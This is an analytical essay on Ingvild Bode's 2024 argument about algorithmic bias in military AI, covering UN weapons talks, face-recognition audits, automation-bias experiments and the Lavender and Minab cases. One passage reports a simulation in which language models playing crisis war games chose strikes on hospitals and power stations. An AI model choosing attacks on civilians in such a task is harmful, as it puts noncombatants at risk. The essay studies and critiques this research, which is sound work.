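# Ingvild Bode's "Falling under the radar": algorithmic bias in military AI

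## What the post argues and the debate it entered

"Falling under the radar" is an essay on algorithmic bias in military AI by the political scientist Ingvild Bode. It appeared on 14 March 2024 on Humanitarian Law & Policy, the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Bode (2024) argues that autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI will probably treat some groups of people worse than others, that researchers and diplomats have given this too little attention, and that technical fixes alone will not remove the bias.

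Bode was then an associate professor at the Center for War Studies of the University of Southern Denmark. She now directs the centre and leads AutoNorms, a project on how autonomous weapons may change international norms on the use of force, according to the blog's author page (ICRC, *Ingvild Bode*). The essay grew out of a talk she gave in Geneva on 6 March 2024, at a lunchtime event alongside UN talks on autonomous weapons. The diplomatic missions of Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama organised the event with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). It was about "gender glitches", the invitation's term for gender-specific oversights and biases in how people develop, deploy and regulate military AI (UNIDIR, *Fixing Gender Glitches in Military AI*, 2024). Bode's slides, *Gender bias and military applications of AI* (2024), dealt mainly with gender, while the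 essay also covers age and skin tone.

### The terms of the debate

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). An AI decision-support system (AI DSS) is software that analyses data and recommends actions, such as possible targets, to a human who decides. An AI DSS may find a target almost entirely by itself, but a person still has to approve the attack.

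States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty through which they ban or restrict particular kinds of weapon. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that the parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on the subject. The GGE works by consensus, so a single state can keep a sentence out of its reports. Much of its discussion concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. The three main IHL rules on attacks are distinction, which allows attackers to target only fighters and military objects; proportionality, which forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm; and precautions, which requires attackers to take all feasible care.

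"Bias" has at least two technical meanings, and the diplomats have argued over them. Bode defines algorithmic bias as "the application of an algorithm that compounds existing inequities", such as those of race, religion, gender or disability. Her slides credit the definition to a 2021 article on health care by Katherine Igoe. A system that misidentified one person in ten would be inaccurate, and it would also be biased in this sense if most of its mistakes fell on young men of one ethnic group rather than on people at random.

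Many engineers use the word "bias" neutrally, for any skew in how a system behaves. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), give the example of a self-driving car trained on data from London, which will drive better there than elsewhere. A designer may want that kind of skew.

Automation bias, by contrast, is a fault in the user: the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Bode discusses it because a skewed recommendation does more damage when nobody questions it.

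### The argument

Set out as steps, Bode's reasoning runs as follows.

1. Researchers and policymakers have studied algorithmic bias in civilian AI for years and have documented it at length.
2. Military AI uses the same techniques, such as machine learning, and much of it comes from civilian technology companies that increasingly work with armed forces.
3. AWS and other military applications of AI will therefore probably contain algorithmic bias too.
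4. That bias does harm. People may be wrongly judged to be combatants because of their age, gender or skin tone, and the systems also become less reliable and less predictable.
5. Bias is a socio-technical problem: it arises from people and institutions as well as from code and data, and it can enter when developers gather data, when they design a system and when people use it.
6. Technical fixes are therefore not enough, and the GGE should give bias more dedicated attention as it turns to putting its ideas into practice.

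Bode's evidence of bias comes from civilian systems, above all facial recognition, so much of her argument depends on whether it carries over to military AI. She cites no measurement of bias in a fielded weapon. Civilian and military systems share techniques, which is a good reason to expect the same kinds of failure but doesn't show how large the failures will be. Bode thinks they could be worse in military systems, since the available training data may come from a single conflict or type of operation. Her argument applies most directly to systems that classify people, and less to a weapon that only recognises warships.

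The last step does not strictly follow, because a fault can have social roots and still have a technical remedy. If a data set contains too few women, adding more may help, whatever caused the shortage. Bode has better support in her observation that some systems worked acceptably in testing before researchers found gender bias in them. Her conclusion is also modest. She says that technical solutions will not suffice, which still leaves them a large role, and she also asks for changes in who works in engineering and in the culture of the profession. At the same event, Mohan (2024) proposed a similar mixture in *Fixing Gender Glitches in Military AI*, combining corrected data sets and gender-specific training with a more diverse technical workforce.

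Bode is also answering states, which she says often justify military AI on the ground that it will make war more rational and predictable than human judgement does. An obvious reply to her is that human targeting is already biased. Blanchard and Bruun point to a long literature on this bias, including work on the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. Bode denies that humans and machines can be separated, because human judgement goes into an AI system at every stage of its life, and she does not try to settle which is worse.

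Algorithmic bias in military AI had received more attention than the phrase "under the radar" suggests. Bode lists some exceptions, chiefly a 2021 UNIDIR report, *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, and policy briefs from the Observer Research Foundation and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Other examples include UNIDIR's *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, the ninth paper in a series on such weapons, and *AI is Often Biased* (2021), in which The Global Observatory asked whether UN member states would acknowledge the problem. The title also fits poorly with the end of Bode's essay, where she calls algorithmic bias "firmly recognised as a major risk factor" in military AI.

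The two statements are consistent if the complaint is that bias was not discussed in depth. Many lists of principles for responsible military AI mentioned bias, but few people had worked out what it would do in a war or what to do about it. Later writers made much the same complaint. Blanchard and Bruun found in December 2024 that states rarely discussed bias in depth, and the ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), on the same blog, described discussion of the resulting harm and its remedies as still relatively absent.

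### What the essay leaves out

Bode writes throughout of "AWS and other military applications of AI" and does not treat decision-support systems separately, which was a gap for a reader in 2024. The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025) has since described a growing concern that the focus on autonomous weapons draws attention away from other military AI, which may be more influential and more widely deployed. The gap also matters for Bode's argument, because automation bias requires a human who receives advice and could reject it. An autonomous weapon involves no such person at the moment of attack, although commanders may still trust it too much when they decide to use it.

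Bode is just as brief on the law, saying that bias can cause "legal and moral harms" without connecting them to particular rules of international humanitarian law (IHL). Wrongly judging a civilian to be a combatant is plainly a problem under the principle of distinction, but it is less clear whether a state breaks the law when its system makes that mistake more often with one group than with another, if nobody intended the disparity.

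Six months later she took up both matters with Ishmael Bhila, a doctoral researcher at Paderborn University. *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (Bode and Bhila, 2024) traces bias through the life of such a system, from the data set to the review after use. It also cites the rules of international humanitarian law against adverse distinction, which means unfavourable treatment on grounds such as race, sex or religion.

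### Bias in the weapons talks before March 2024

The GGE had dealt with the subject indirectly for years. At its first formal meeting, in 2017, the United States proposed directing prohibitions at "intentional wrongdoing" and classed unintended consequences as accidents or equipment malfunctions, which do not violate the law of war. Nobody was discussing racial bias at that point, but under this proposal a system that unintentionally singled out one ethnic group would count as a malfunction rather than a violation. In 2018 the ICRC briefly mentioned built-in algorithmic bias as one possible cause of unpredictable weapons.

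According to the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, an early version of the draft report in 2019 included a paragraph on the risk that these weapons would compound social injustices such as racial and gender discrimination. Chengeta says no state objected to the paragraph during the discussion, yet it was missing from the version that delegates received later that evening. South Africa and Canada asked why, but the paragraph stayed out. The text kept only a milder remark that possible bias in data sets needed further clarification.

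Over the next few years, a group of mostly smaller states pressed for more. Ten of them, including Argentina, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Palestine, wrote in a joint paper in 2021 that "weapon systems are not neutral" and that data sets can perpetuate or amplify social biases. A partly overlapping group drafted a new protocol to the CCW that would require each party to ensure that its weapons did not rely on such data sets. The United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and Australia wrote mainly about other risks, such as unintended engagements, loss of control and terrorists acquiring the weapons. Almost none of their submissions mentioned racial, ethnic or gender bias.

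The disagreement peaked on 17 May 2023, when delegates discussed a draft report that referred briefly to automation bias and "unintended bias". The Philippines asked for a clearer reference to racial and gender bias. Canada wanted the text to name ethnicity, gender, age and disability. Costa Rica, Panama and Mexico supported them, and Mexico asked for measures to prevent algorithmic bias, not just mitigate it. The next day's draft did not mention race. The final report had none of the stronger language. It encouraged measures to "reduce automation bias in system operators" and to "reduce unintended bias" in the AI capabilities of weapons. UNIDIR (2024) notes in a factsheet on gender and autonomous weapons that gender bias was missing from the GGE's final documents in 2022 and 2023, although it was on the agenda both years.

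In *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, Moyes (2023) reports that on the last day of the session, at Russia's insistence, the meeting ejected observer states, international organisations and civil society before the GGE adopted its report in the early hours of the following morning. Only five African states attended that week, and only Algeria and South Africa spoke, both very briefly. Poor attendance can't fully explain the lack of stronger wording, though, because the states that wanted it were in the room and asked for it, but the consensus rule meant that their requests weren't enough.

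The phrase that survived was probably modelled on a US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in January 2023. As Blanchard and Bruun quote it, the directive commits the department to "minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". The GGE used very similar wording four months later, although the resemblance does not prove that one came from the other. The United States therefore had a policy on bias at home while its submissions in Geneva hardly mentioned the subject. Bode and Bhila allow that there may be a technical reason for "unintended", since every AI system gives some features more weight than others and is in that sense biased by design. But they object that the phrase leaves out who gets hurt.

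### The 2024 working paper

GCSP's *Signs of Progress Towards LAWS Regulation* (2024) explains that the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC appealed in October 2023 for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and that in November the CCW's parties gave the GGE a more focused three-year mandate to formulate "a set of elements" for an instrument. These events had raised the stakes by the time Bode spoke in Geneva, because wording on bias that the group settled under this mandate might end up in a treaty.

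At the first session, from 4 to 8 March 2024, several states submitted a working paper, "Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons". Bode described the session as the GGE's most substantive discussion of bias to date and mentioned this paper first. The sponsors pointed to growing documentation of gender and racial bias in AI and wrote that data-based systems reproduce existing inequalities. According to UNIDIR's factsheet, the paper highlights ways to address such biases.

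Sources differ on how many states sponsored the paper. Bode names Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama, which also organised the side event. The campaign group Reaching Critical Will lists the same six in its archive, *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024). Blanchard and Bruun add Austria, Belgium and Uruguay, for a total of nine. UNIDIR's *What Works to Tackle Biases in Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), the announcement of a second side event that August, gives the number as ten. More states probably signed on after the paper first circulated. Even ten sponsors were a small share of the convention's more than 120 parties, but they included Germany and Canada, so concern about bias was no longer confined to states without large defence industries.

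Delegates at the same session agreed little on what "bias" means. On 6 March, the day of Bode's talk, the United States, South Korea and Austria spoke in a debate that Blanchard and Bruun cite as an example of states disputing whether bias is wanted or unwanted, intended or unintended. Acheson (2024) wrote *Red Flags of Automating Violence* for Reaching Critical Will, which wants autonomous weapons banned. Acheson credits the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an expert group, with challenging American attempts to qualify the terms "bias" and "discrimination".

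## How bias enters through data and design

Whether a bias counts as "unintended", the word negotiators kept in 2023, depends partly on how it got into the system. In the follow-up essay, Bode and Bhila combine Bode's three stages of data, design and use with three categories that the technology scholars Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 1996. Preexisting bias comes from society's institutions, practices and attitudes. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system.

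The stages describe when bias enters a system rather than where it comes from, which is what the categories describe, so the two overlap but don't match exactly. For example, an engineer's prejudice about who looks dangerous is a preexisting bias, but it may not enter the system until design, when the engineer labels images.

### Biased data

Developers train a machine-learning system to tell fighters from civilians by giving it many examples, usually labelled with the right answer, rather than by writing a rule. A training procedure adjusts the system's internal settings until its answers mostly match the labels.

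Some training examples contain stereotypes in their wording or imagery. Others mislead because of how often they appear. Bode imagines a set of pictures in which more of the physicists are men than women. Every picture could be accurate, and the set would still mislead a system trained on it. Having too few examples of a group causes different problems from having too many. A system trained on few examples of women in rural dress will judge them poorly. If most of its examples of fighters come from one ethnic group, it may learn to treat that group's ordinary features as signs of a fighter.

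Class imbalance is a common form of this problem. Training normally minimises the average error over all examples. If 95% of them show group A and 5% show group B, an improvement on A counts for nineteen times as much as the same improvement on B, so a small gain on A can outweigh a much larger loss on B. The same arithmetic applies to classes in the strict sense, which are the categories that the system has to tell apart, such as fighter and civilian. Where one person in fifty is a fighter, a system that calls everybody a civilian is right 98% of the time but never identifies a fighter.

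The labels on training examples can also be wrong, and this is probably a bigger problem for armies than for most civilian developers. Records can usually settle whether a photograph shows a particular person, but "suspected militant" is an analyst's judgement, perhaps based on a man's age, his religion or the company he kept. Bode and Bhila raise this problem about "kill lists", and give the example of a system that rests on the assumption that any devout Muslim is extreme. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help, because a system that learned such labels perfectly would reproduce the analysts' assumptions and still get full marks when tested against the same labels.

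### Biased design

Developers choose which features the system may use, how to label the examples, what kind of model to train and how to judge the result. Leaving out ethnicity may achieve little if the system still has data on someone's neighbourhood or clothing, since these can stand in for it. Bode and Bhila point to Project Maven, a US military AI programme that began as a data-labelling effort for the campaign against ISIS, so its developers had certain groups of people in mind from the start. This is a good reason to retest the system before using it in a different war, though it doesn't prove that Maven misidentified members of those groups more often than others.

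Bode and Bhila also mention a more technical design fault, overfitting, which normally means that a model has learned quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. But they describe categories too rough to capture the relevant trends, which sounds closer to what engineers call underfitting. Either fault could hurt a group whose members look or behave differently from the people in the data.

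Neural networks also make bias hard to spot, because they don't list the reasons for an output in a readable form. Developers may not notice that a system is classifying a man by his headscarf rather than his rifle. They have to test the system to find out, and how they report the results then matters a great deal.

Suppose, for example, that two groups each contain 5,000 civilians and 100 fighters. A system detects 90% of the fighters in both groups but wrongly flags 1% of the civilians in group A and 4% of those in group B.

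| | Group A | Group B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 180 of 200 |
| Civilians flagged | 50 of 5,000 (1%) | 200 of 5,000 (4%) | 250 of 10,000 (2.5%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 31% | 42% |

A developer could truthfully report that the system finds 90% of fighters and wrongly flags 2.5% of civilians. Those figures don't show that civilians in group B are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group A, or that more than two-thirds of the flags in group B are wrong. Even in group A, over a third of the flags are wrong, because civilians so outnumber fighters that a small error rate produces many errors.

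Equalising the error rates would not make the groups equal in every respect. Suppose engineers cut the false alarms in group B to 1%, but that group contained only 20 fighters. The system would then flag 18 fighters and 50 civilians, so about 26% of its flags in that group would be right, compared with 64% in group A. Someone has to make a judgement, which is not an engineering one, about whether equal error rates or equally reliable flags matter more.

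### What tests of face software have found

The best-known measurement of this kind, now mostly of historical interest, is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). It tested gender classification products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The study grouped the faces by sex and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. IBM's product misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women but only 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%, for Face++.

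The products tested in *Gender Shades* classified faces as male or female. Bode writes that the worst model "did not recognise faces of dark-skinned women 1/3 of the time", which suggests that it failed to find or identify them. An army trying to identify someone would need face matching, which *Gender Shades* didn't test. Her broader point holds despite this slip, because the study shows a product performing badly on one group while its average looked respectable.

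The cause of the products' failures is less certain. The companies did not disclose their training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could only suggest that it contained too few faces like those of the darker-skinned women. To check whether poor photographs were to blame, they looked at the South African members alone, whose pictures were of consistent quality, and the gap remained. They also found a weakness in the tests that developers relied on. In a face benchmark that the US government had released as geographically diverse, darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the 500 people, so a product could fail on nearly all of them and still score well.

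After the study came out, the companies it named updated their products and substantially reduced the gaps, according to the review of earlier work in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). Recent British tests of face-matching software give a better idea of current performance. The software scores how similar two faces are and reports a possible match only if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but also makes the software miss more true ones.

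The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers a Cognitec product that British police use to search custody photographs. The laboratory ran pictures of 401 volunteers against about 180,000 custody images. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Its bias showed up in searches for people who weren't in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, it wrongly offered a candidate in 0.04% of these searches for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

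A newer algorithm did far better on the same collection of pictures. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a range of thresholds at which the software made no mistakes, so there was no gap between groups. Gaps appeared outside that range. At one very strict threshold, the software identified 95.3% of the Black men and 90.2% of the Black women.

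The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) concerns cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, differences between groups were not statistically significant. But only three volunteers set off a false alert at that setting, even with a watchlist of 180,000 faces. All three were Asian or Black, but three is too few to establish a gap or rule one out. At thresholds of 50 and below, the differences were statistically significant.

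How much worse face recognition performs on darker-skinned women depends on the product and the setting, so it is no longer accurate to say that the technology in general fails them a third of the time. Bias persists in practice, however. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian story, reports an inspectorate's finding from that November that the police algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

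### From civilian to military systems

Bode's first reason for thinking that bias in civilian AI carries over to war is the growing role of civilian companies, and this reason has become stronger since she wrote. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, lists US defence contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, as well as Defense Llama, a planning tool that Scale AI built from Meta's Llama 3 language model. In such cases the armed forces are adapting the civilian product itself, so any bias in it may remain unless the adaptation removes it.

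An obvious objection to relying on evidence from face software is that many weapons don't use faces to identify targets. They detect the shape of a tank, the heat of an engine or the signal of a radar, none of which indicates a person's ethnicity. That evidence is close to irrelevant for a missile that homes in on radar transmitters.

Other systems do select people. Ukraine has used Clearview AI's facial recognition software to identify enemies, and the suspect lists that Bode and Bhila discuss contain only people. Objects can also stand in for groups of people. If a system learned from one war that fighters drive a certain kind of pickup truck, it might later flag farmers in a region where that truck is popular.

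Military systems may also be harder to get right, and the narrow training data that worry Bode are only one reason. The police tests used volunteers who had stated their own ethnicity, mostly good photographs, and known identities. An army has nothing comparable for civilians in a country where it has not yet fought. Its enemies have reason to change their appearance, and after a strike it may never learn whether the person it killed was a fighter. These problems make large gaps more likely and harder to measure, which may partly explain why so few figures exist.

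Drinkall made one of the few attempts to measure bias in a military setting, though in a simulation. The study tested three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1) in 90 invented crises. The crises began identically except for their location, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each model played ten times in each region. One model ran all six unnamed countries in each crisis, and each country chose up to three actions a turn for 14 turns. The 30 available actions ranged from diplomatic messages to strikes on airbases, power stations and hospitals.

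The location made no detectable difference to how often the models struck purely civilian targets. The choice of model mattered more. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per crisis, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90, although only the gap between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant. Some regional differences appeared for "dual-use" targets, such as ports and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini struck these 1.82 times as often in the Middle East and 1.56 times as often in Eastern Europe, while Llama struck them 1.48 times as often in Eastern Europe.

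These results provide little evidence for or against Bode's argument. Ten runs per model and region could easily miss a moderate effect, as Drinkall acknowledges, and half of the available actions were strikes, which may have made the models more aggressive. More importantly, changing the place name is a weak test of prejudice against people. The countries were anonymous, and the models never had to judge whether a particular person was a fighter. Drinkall suggests that later studies use real countries and look for bias related to race, culture and religion.

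### How far technical fixes go

Engineers have several remedies for biased data and design. Rebalancing means collecting more examples of an underrepresented group, generating artificial ones, or giving the existing ones more weight in training. It is effective against class imbalance if the labels are accurate. Regularisation adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. To reduce bias, engineers use a penalty that grows with the difference in error rates between groups. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) combined such a penalty with other training methods and considerably narrowed the gaps between groups defined by age, race and gender, while overall accuracy stayed competitive.

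Auditing means testing a system separately on each group, and ideally on combinations of traits. *CIFA* (2026), a method for auditing face analysis, also accounts for visual context, since a system may fail one group only in certain surroundings. For an army, relevant conditions might include dust, darkness or a camera directly overhead. Developers then correct the weaknesses the audit finds and repeat the same audit.

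Together with the Idemia result, this counts against the view that technical fixes are mostly cosmetic. A better algorithm at a well-chosen threshold removed every measurable gap, at least on good photographs, without any change in society's attitudes. Bode's general argument that bias is inherent in society, and therefore in AI, can't be right if it means that every system must show measurable bias whatever its engineers do.

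Bode's argument is stronger if the claim is that institutions decide whether a fix takes effect, and a case from the British police supports that claim. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the Cognitec software was biased. The chiefs' national council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

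Some of the lost leads were presumably correct, so the forces were not simply defending prejudice. On the laboratory's good photographs, a threshold of 0.9 removed all the false matches, and the system still found 91.9% of the people in the database. It would probably do worse on blurred pictures from security cameras. The police had to weigh catching suspects against sparing innocent people, and they chose to keep the leads. A commander who wants more targets could face the same choice.

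The software was also out of date. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes Cognitec as saying that upgrades since version 5.5, the one the police use, have greatly reduced its bias. Cognitec has an interest in saying so, but if it is true, a fix was available and nobody had installed it. The newer Idemia algorithm won't resolve the problem by itself, because its settings also matter. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the recommended settings will follow the evidence, but the police may consider changing them later for operational policy reasons.

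Bode's remedy focuses on the people who build the systems. She notes that technology firms employ few women, members of minorities or people over 40, and that engineering still tends to associate expertise with men and particular ethnic backgrounds. She therefore wants the profession to change its habits as well as train more people from under-represented groups. This is plausible, because people who expect the software to misjudge them or their parents may think of tests that others would not.

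She does not compare systems built by diverse and uniform teams, so her essay gives a reason to expect an effect but does not show how large it is. *Gender Shades* offers some indirect support. None of the three companies' documentation reported results on the existing benchmarks for gender classification, and the accuracy gaps came to light because two researchers, Buolamwini at MIT and Gebru at Microsoft's own research arm, looked for them. But a buyer could get much the same result by refusing any product without separate error rates for each group, whoever built it. More diverse engineering teams would also have done little about the police threshold, because the software's users were the ones who wanted it lowered.

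## How bias arises when people use the system

Bode calls her third stage "bias in use". Using a biased system more widely multiplies its errors, and people who act on its outputs create new data that carry the same bias. Automation bias also arises at this stage. Bias can increase even when nobody changes the software, as happened when British police chiefs went back to a lower threshold and their searches became more biased.

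Bode and Bhila point out that emergent bias can arise in military decision support because commanders at several levels interpret the output, and each may bring their own values to it. Suppose an intelligence unit uses software to list people worth watching, and another unit later treats the list as a set of targets. An error rate the first unit could tolerate becomes deadly when the second unit acts on the list, and most of the harm falls on whichever group the software already misjudged.

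### Feedback loops

The invented example of groups A and B shows how a feedback loop can start. The system flagged 140 of the 5,100 people in group A and 290 of the 5,100 in group B, and all of the extra 150 were civilians. If the army records every flag as a confirmed fighter, its data will put the share of fighters at 2.7% in group A and 5.7% in group B, when the true figure is 2.0% in both. If developers retrain the system on these records, it will learn to treat belonging to group B as evidence that a person is a fighter. It will then probably flag people in that group on weaker grounds, and the next records will overstate the number of fighters in group B even more.

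How far this goes depends on how well anyone checks the flags before they enter the records.

| What the army records | Apparent share of fighters in group A | Apparent share of fighters in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 2.7% | 5.7% |
| Flags left after reviewers remove half of the wrong ones | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Flags left after reviewers remove all of the wrong ones | 1.8% | 1.8% |

If reviewers catch every wrong flag, the figure is still slightly below the truth, because the system misses one fighter in ten. But the groups look alike, so the system doesn't learn a false difference between them when it is retrained. If reviewers check less carefully, the gap between the groups narrows but doesn't close. Reviewers who already suspect group B might also let more of its wrong flags through.

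Bode and Bhila imagine a system that keeps picking out people of one gender and appearance from one neighbourhood until it treats everyone who fits the description as a threat. They worry most about systems that keep learning while in use. Many models don't, because their developers change the settings only in updates. With these models, bias can grow this way only through what people do, for instance when analysts look for new suspects among the contacts of those already flagged.

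Bode and Bhila expect armies to use these systems to connect more and more people to an initial list. The link may be as weak as having gone to the same school as a combatant, an example the lawyer Viveros Álvarez (2024) gives in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*. If each wrongly flagged civilian in the invented example brought five contacts under suspicion, that would add 250 people in group A and 1,000 in group B.

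An army could catch such errors afterwards. Bode and Bhila treat this post-use review as a separate stage, in which the army checks whether the system performed as its developers intended. That requires good records. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026) quotes a US military spokesperson as saying that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. An army that doesn't know when it used AI can't work out how often its AI-assisted strikes go wrong, let alone which groups the mistakes harm most.

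### Whether people question the advice

Bode took her evidence for automation bias from studies outside the armed forces. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) have since tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, some of it wrong, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. For their main comparison, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians did so in 9.0%.

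Those percentages understate the problem because they cover all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice, the study's statistical model gives a cadet an 8.3% chance of following it and a civilian an 18.2% chance. The cadets' rate suggests that future officers would not accept whatever a machine told them, but an army that handles thousands of recommendations could still follow many wrong ones.

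The difference between the cadets and the civilians remained when Kahn and colleagues allowed for scores in the practice rounds. This adjustment matters because the cadets averaged 77% correct in those rounds and the civilians 52%, which is hardly better than guessing between two options, and people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice.

Bode and Bhila suggest that a questionable decision may pass because people see a machine as more trustworthy than a human. But across all rounds, the cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from the AI (6.5%) as after advice from the analyst (6.1%). They were influenced more by how much testing the source had supposedly undergone, switching in 8.5% of cases when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Relying on testing is sensible, but it leaves them exposed to bias that averages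 hide. If a system tested well overall but badly on one ethnic group, it would have a good reputation, and its users would have no reason to be more careful with that group.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure may overstate distrust, because it seems to include everyone who kept their first answer, and many may have kept it because it was already right and the AI agreed.

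The experiment has other limits. Cadets are not serving officers, and an exercise done for a tiny amount of course credit is very different from combat. Because the task was to identify aircraft, it could not test the effect of users' prejudice about people. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, in which a user fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so greater familiarity with AI may explain part of the difference. The wrong advice was random, whereas Bode worries about advice that is repeatedly wrong in the same direction.

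A study that Bode and Bhila cite is closer to her concern. Vicente and Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether an image of tissue contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave correct advice on every kind of sample except one, on which it was always wrong. In the second of three experiments, people who had the AI's help misjudged those samples 35% of the time, compared with 6% for people who worked alone.

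The researchers then took the AI away. Its former users still got 18% of the problem samples wrong, against 5% for those who had never had its help. They also leaned towards the AI's mistake on evenly mixed samples, which it had never advised them on. Most of them (58%) had noticed that the AI made errors. In the third experiment, the error rate among people who lost the AI's help barely fell, from 37% to 33%.

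If this happens in armies, withdrawing a biased system won't immediately remove its bias, because the analysts will have learned it. We can't tell from these experiments how long the effect lasts, because the second phase came right after the first. Vicente and Matute acknowledge that some participants may simply have been slow to start looking carefully again. Trained analysts with lives at stake might recover faster than students and online volunteers sorting coloured dots, but they would also have used the system for months rather than minutes.

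Warning people that AI can be wrong helps a little. In a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some participants in advance that AI can be mistaken or biased. In the last experiment, which had 243 participants, those who had read the warning got 32% of the problem samples wrong while the AI was advising them, only slightly fewer than the 35% among those who had not. People without any AI got 4% wrong. The warning helped more once the AI was off, when the error rates were 15% for people who had been warned and 24% for those who had not. An earlier experiment in the series found a clearer benefit while the AI was advising as well, so the evidence is mixed, but an army would be unwise to rely on a written warning.

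### Lavender and Minab

Viveros Álvarez expects automation bias to get worse when a system produces targets faster than people can examine them, until the operator is just pressing a button. Early reports described something similar with Lavender, a decision-support system that Israel has used in Gaza to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. The operators who checked its suggestions reportedly had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. Citing the Washington Post, they argue that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept, which is a matter of Israel's rules of engagement.

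Automation bias may be the wrong name for the fault. Operators show automation bias when they have time to check a target but don't bother because the computer is usually right. But if commanders allow only a few seconds for the check, or accept targets on weak evidence, even sceptical operators will approve many of the same mistakes. These are policy choices, like the police choice of threshold, and training operators to be more critical would not change them.

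Showing algorithmic bias would take evidence that the dispute over checking times does not supply, such as Lavender's error rates for young men and for older men. In *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, Radeljić (2026) makes a much broader and openly polemical accusation. He places Lavender in a system of racial classification and argues that automation lets a state pass off mass killing as algorithmic error. His accusation is mainly against the decision to use such a system on Palestinians at all, so comparing error rates within Gaza could neither prove nor disprove it. Bode's definition, which refers to "the application of an algorithm", may be broad enough to cover that decision. But if it is read that broadly, nobody could find algorithmic bias by testing the software alone.

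The second case is a US missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026) describes it as the worst harm to civilians from US operations in decades. Reported death tolls range from about 120 children to more than 170 people, most of them pupils. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support program named after Project Maven, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

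Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that a Pentagon investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike. Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026, so outsiders rely on press accounts.

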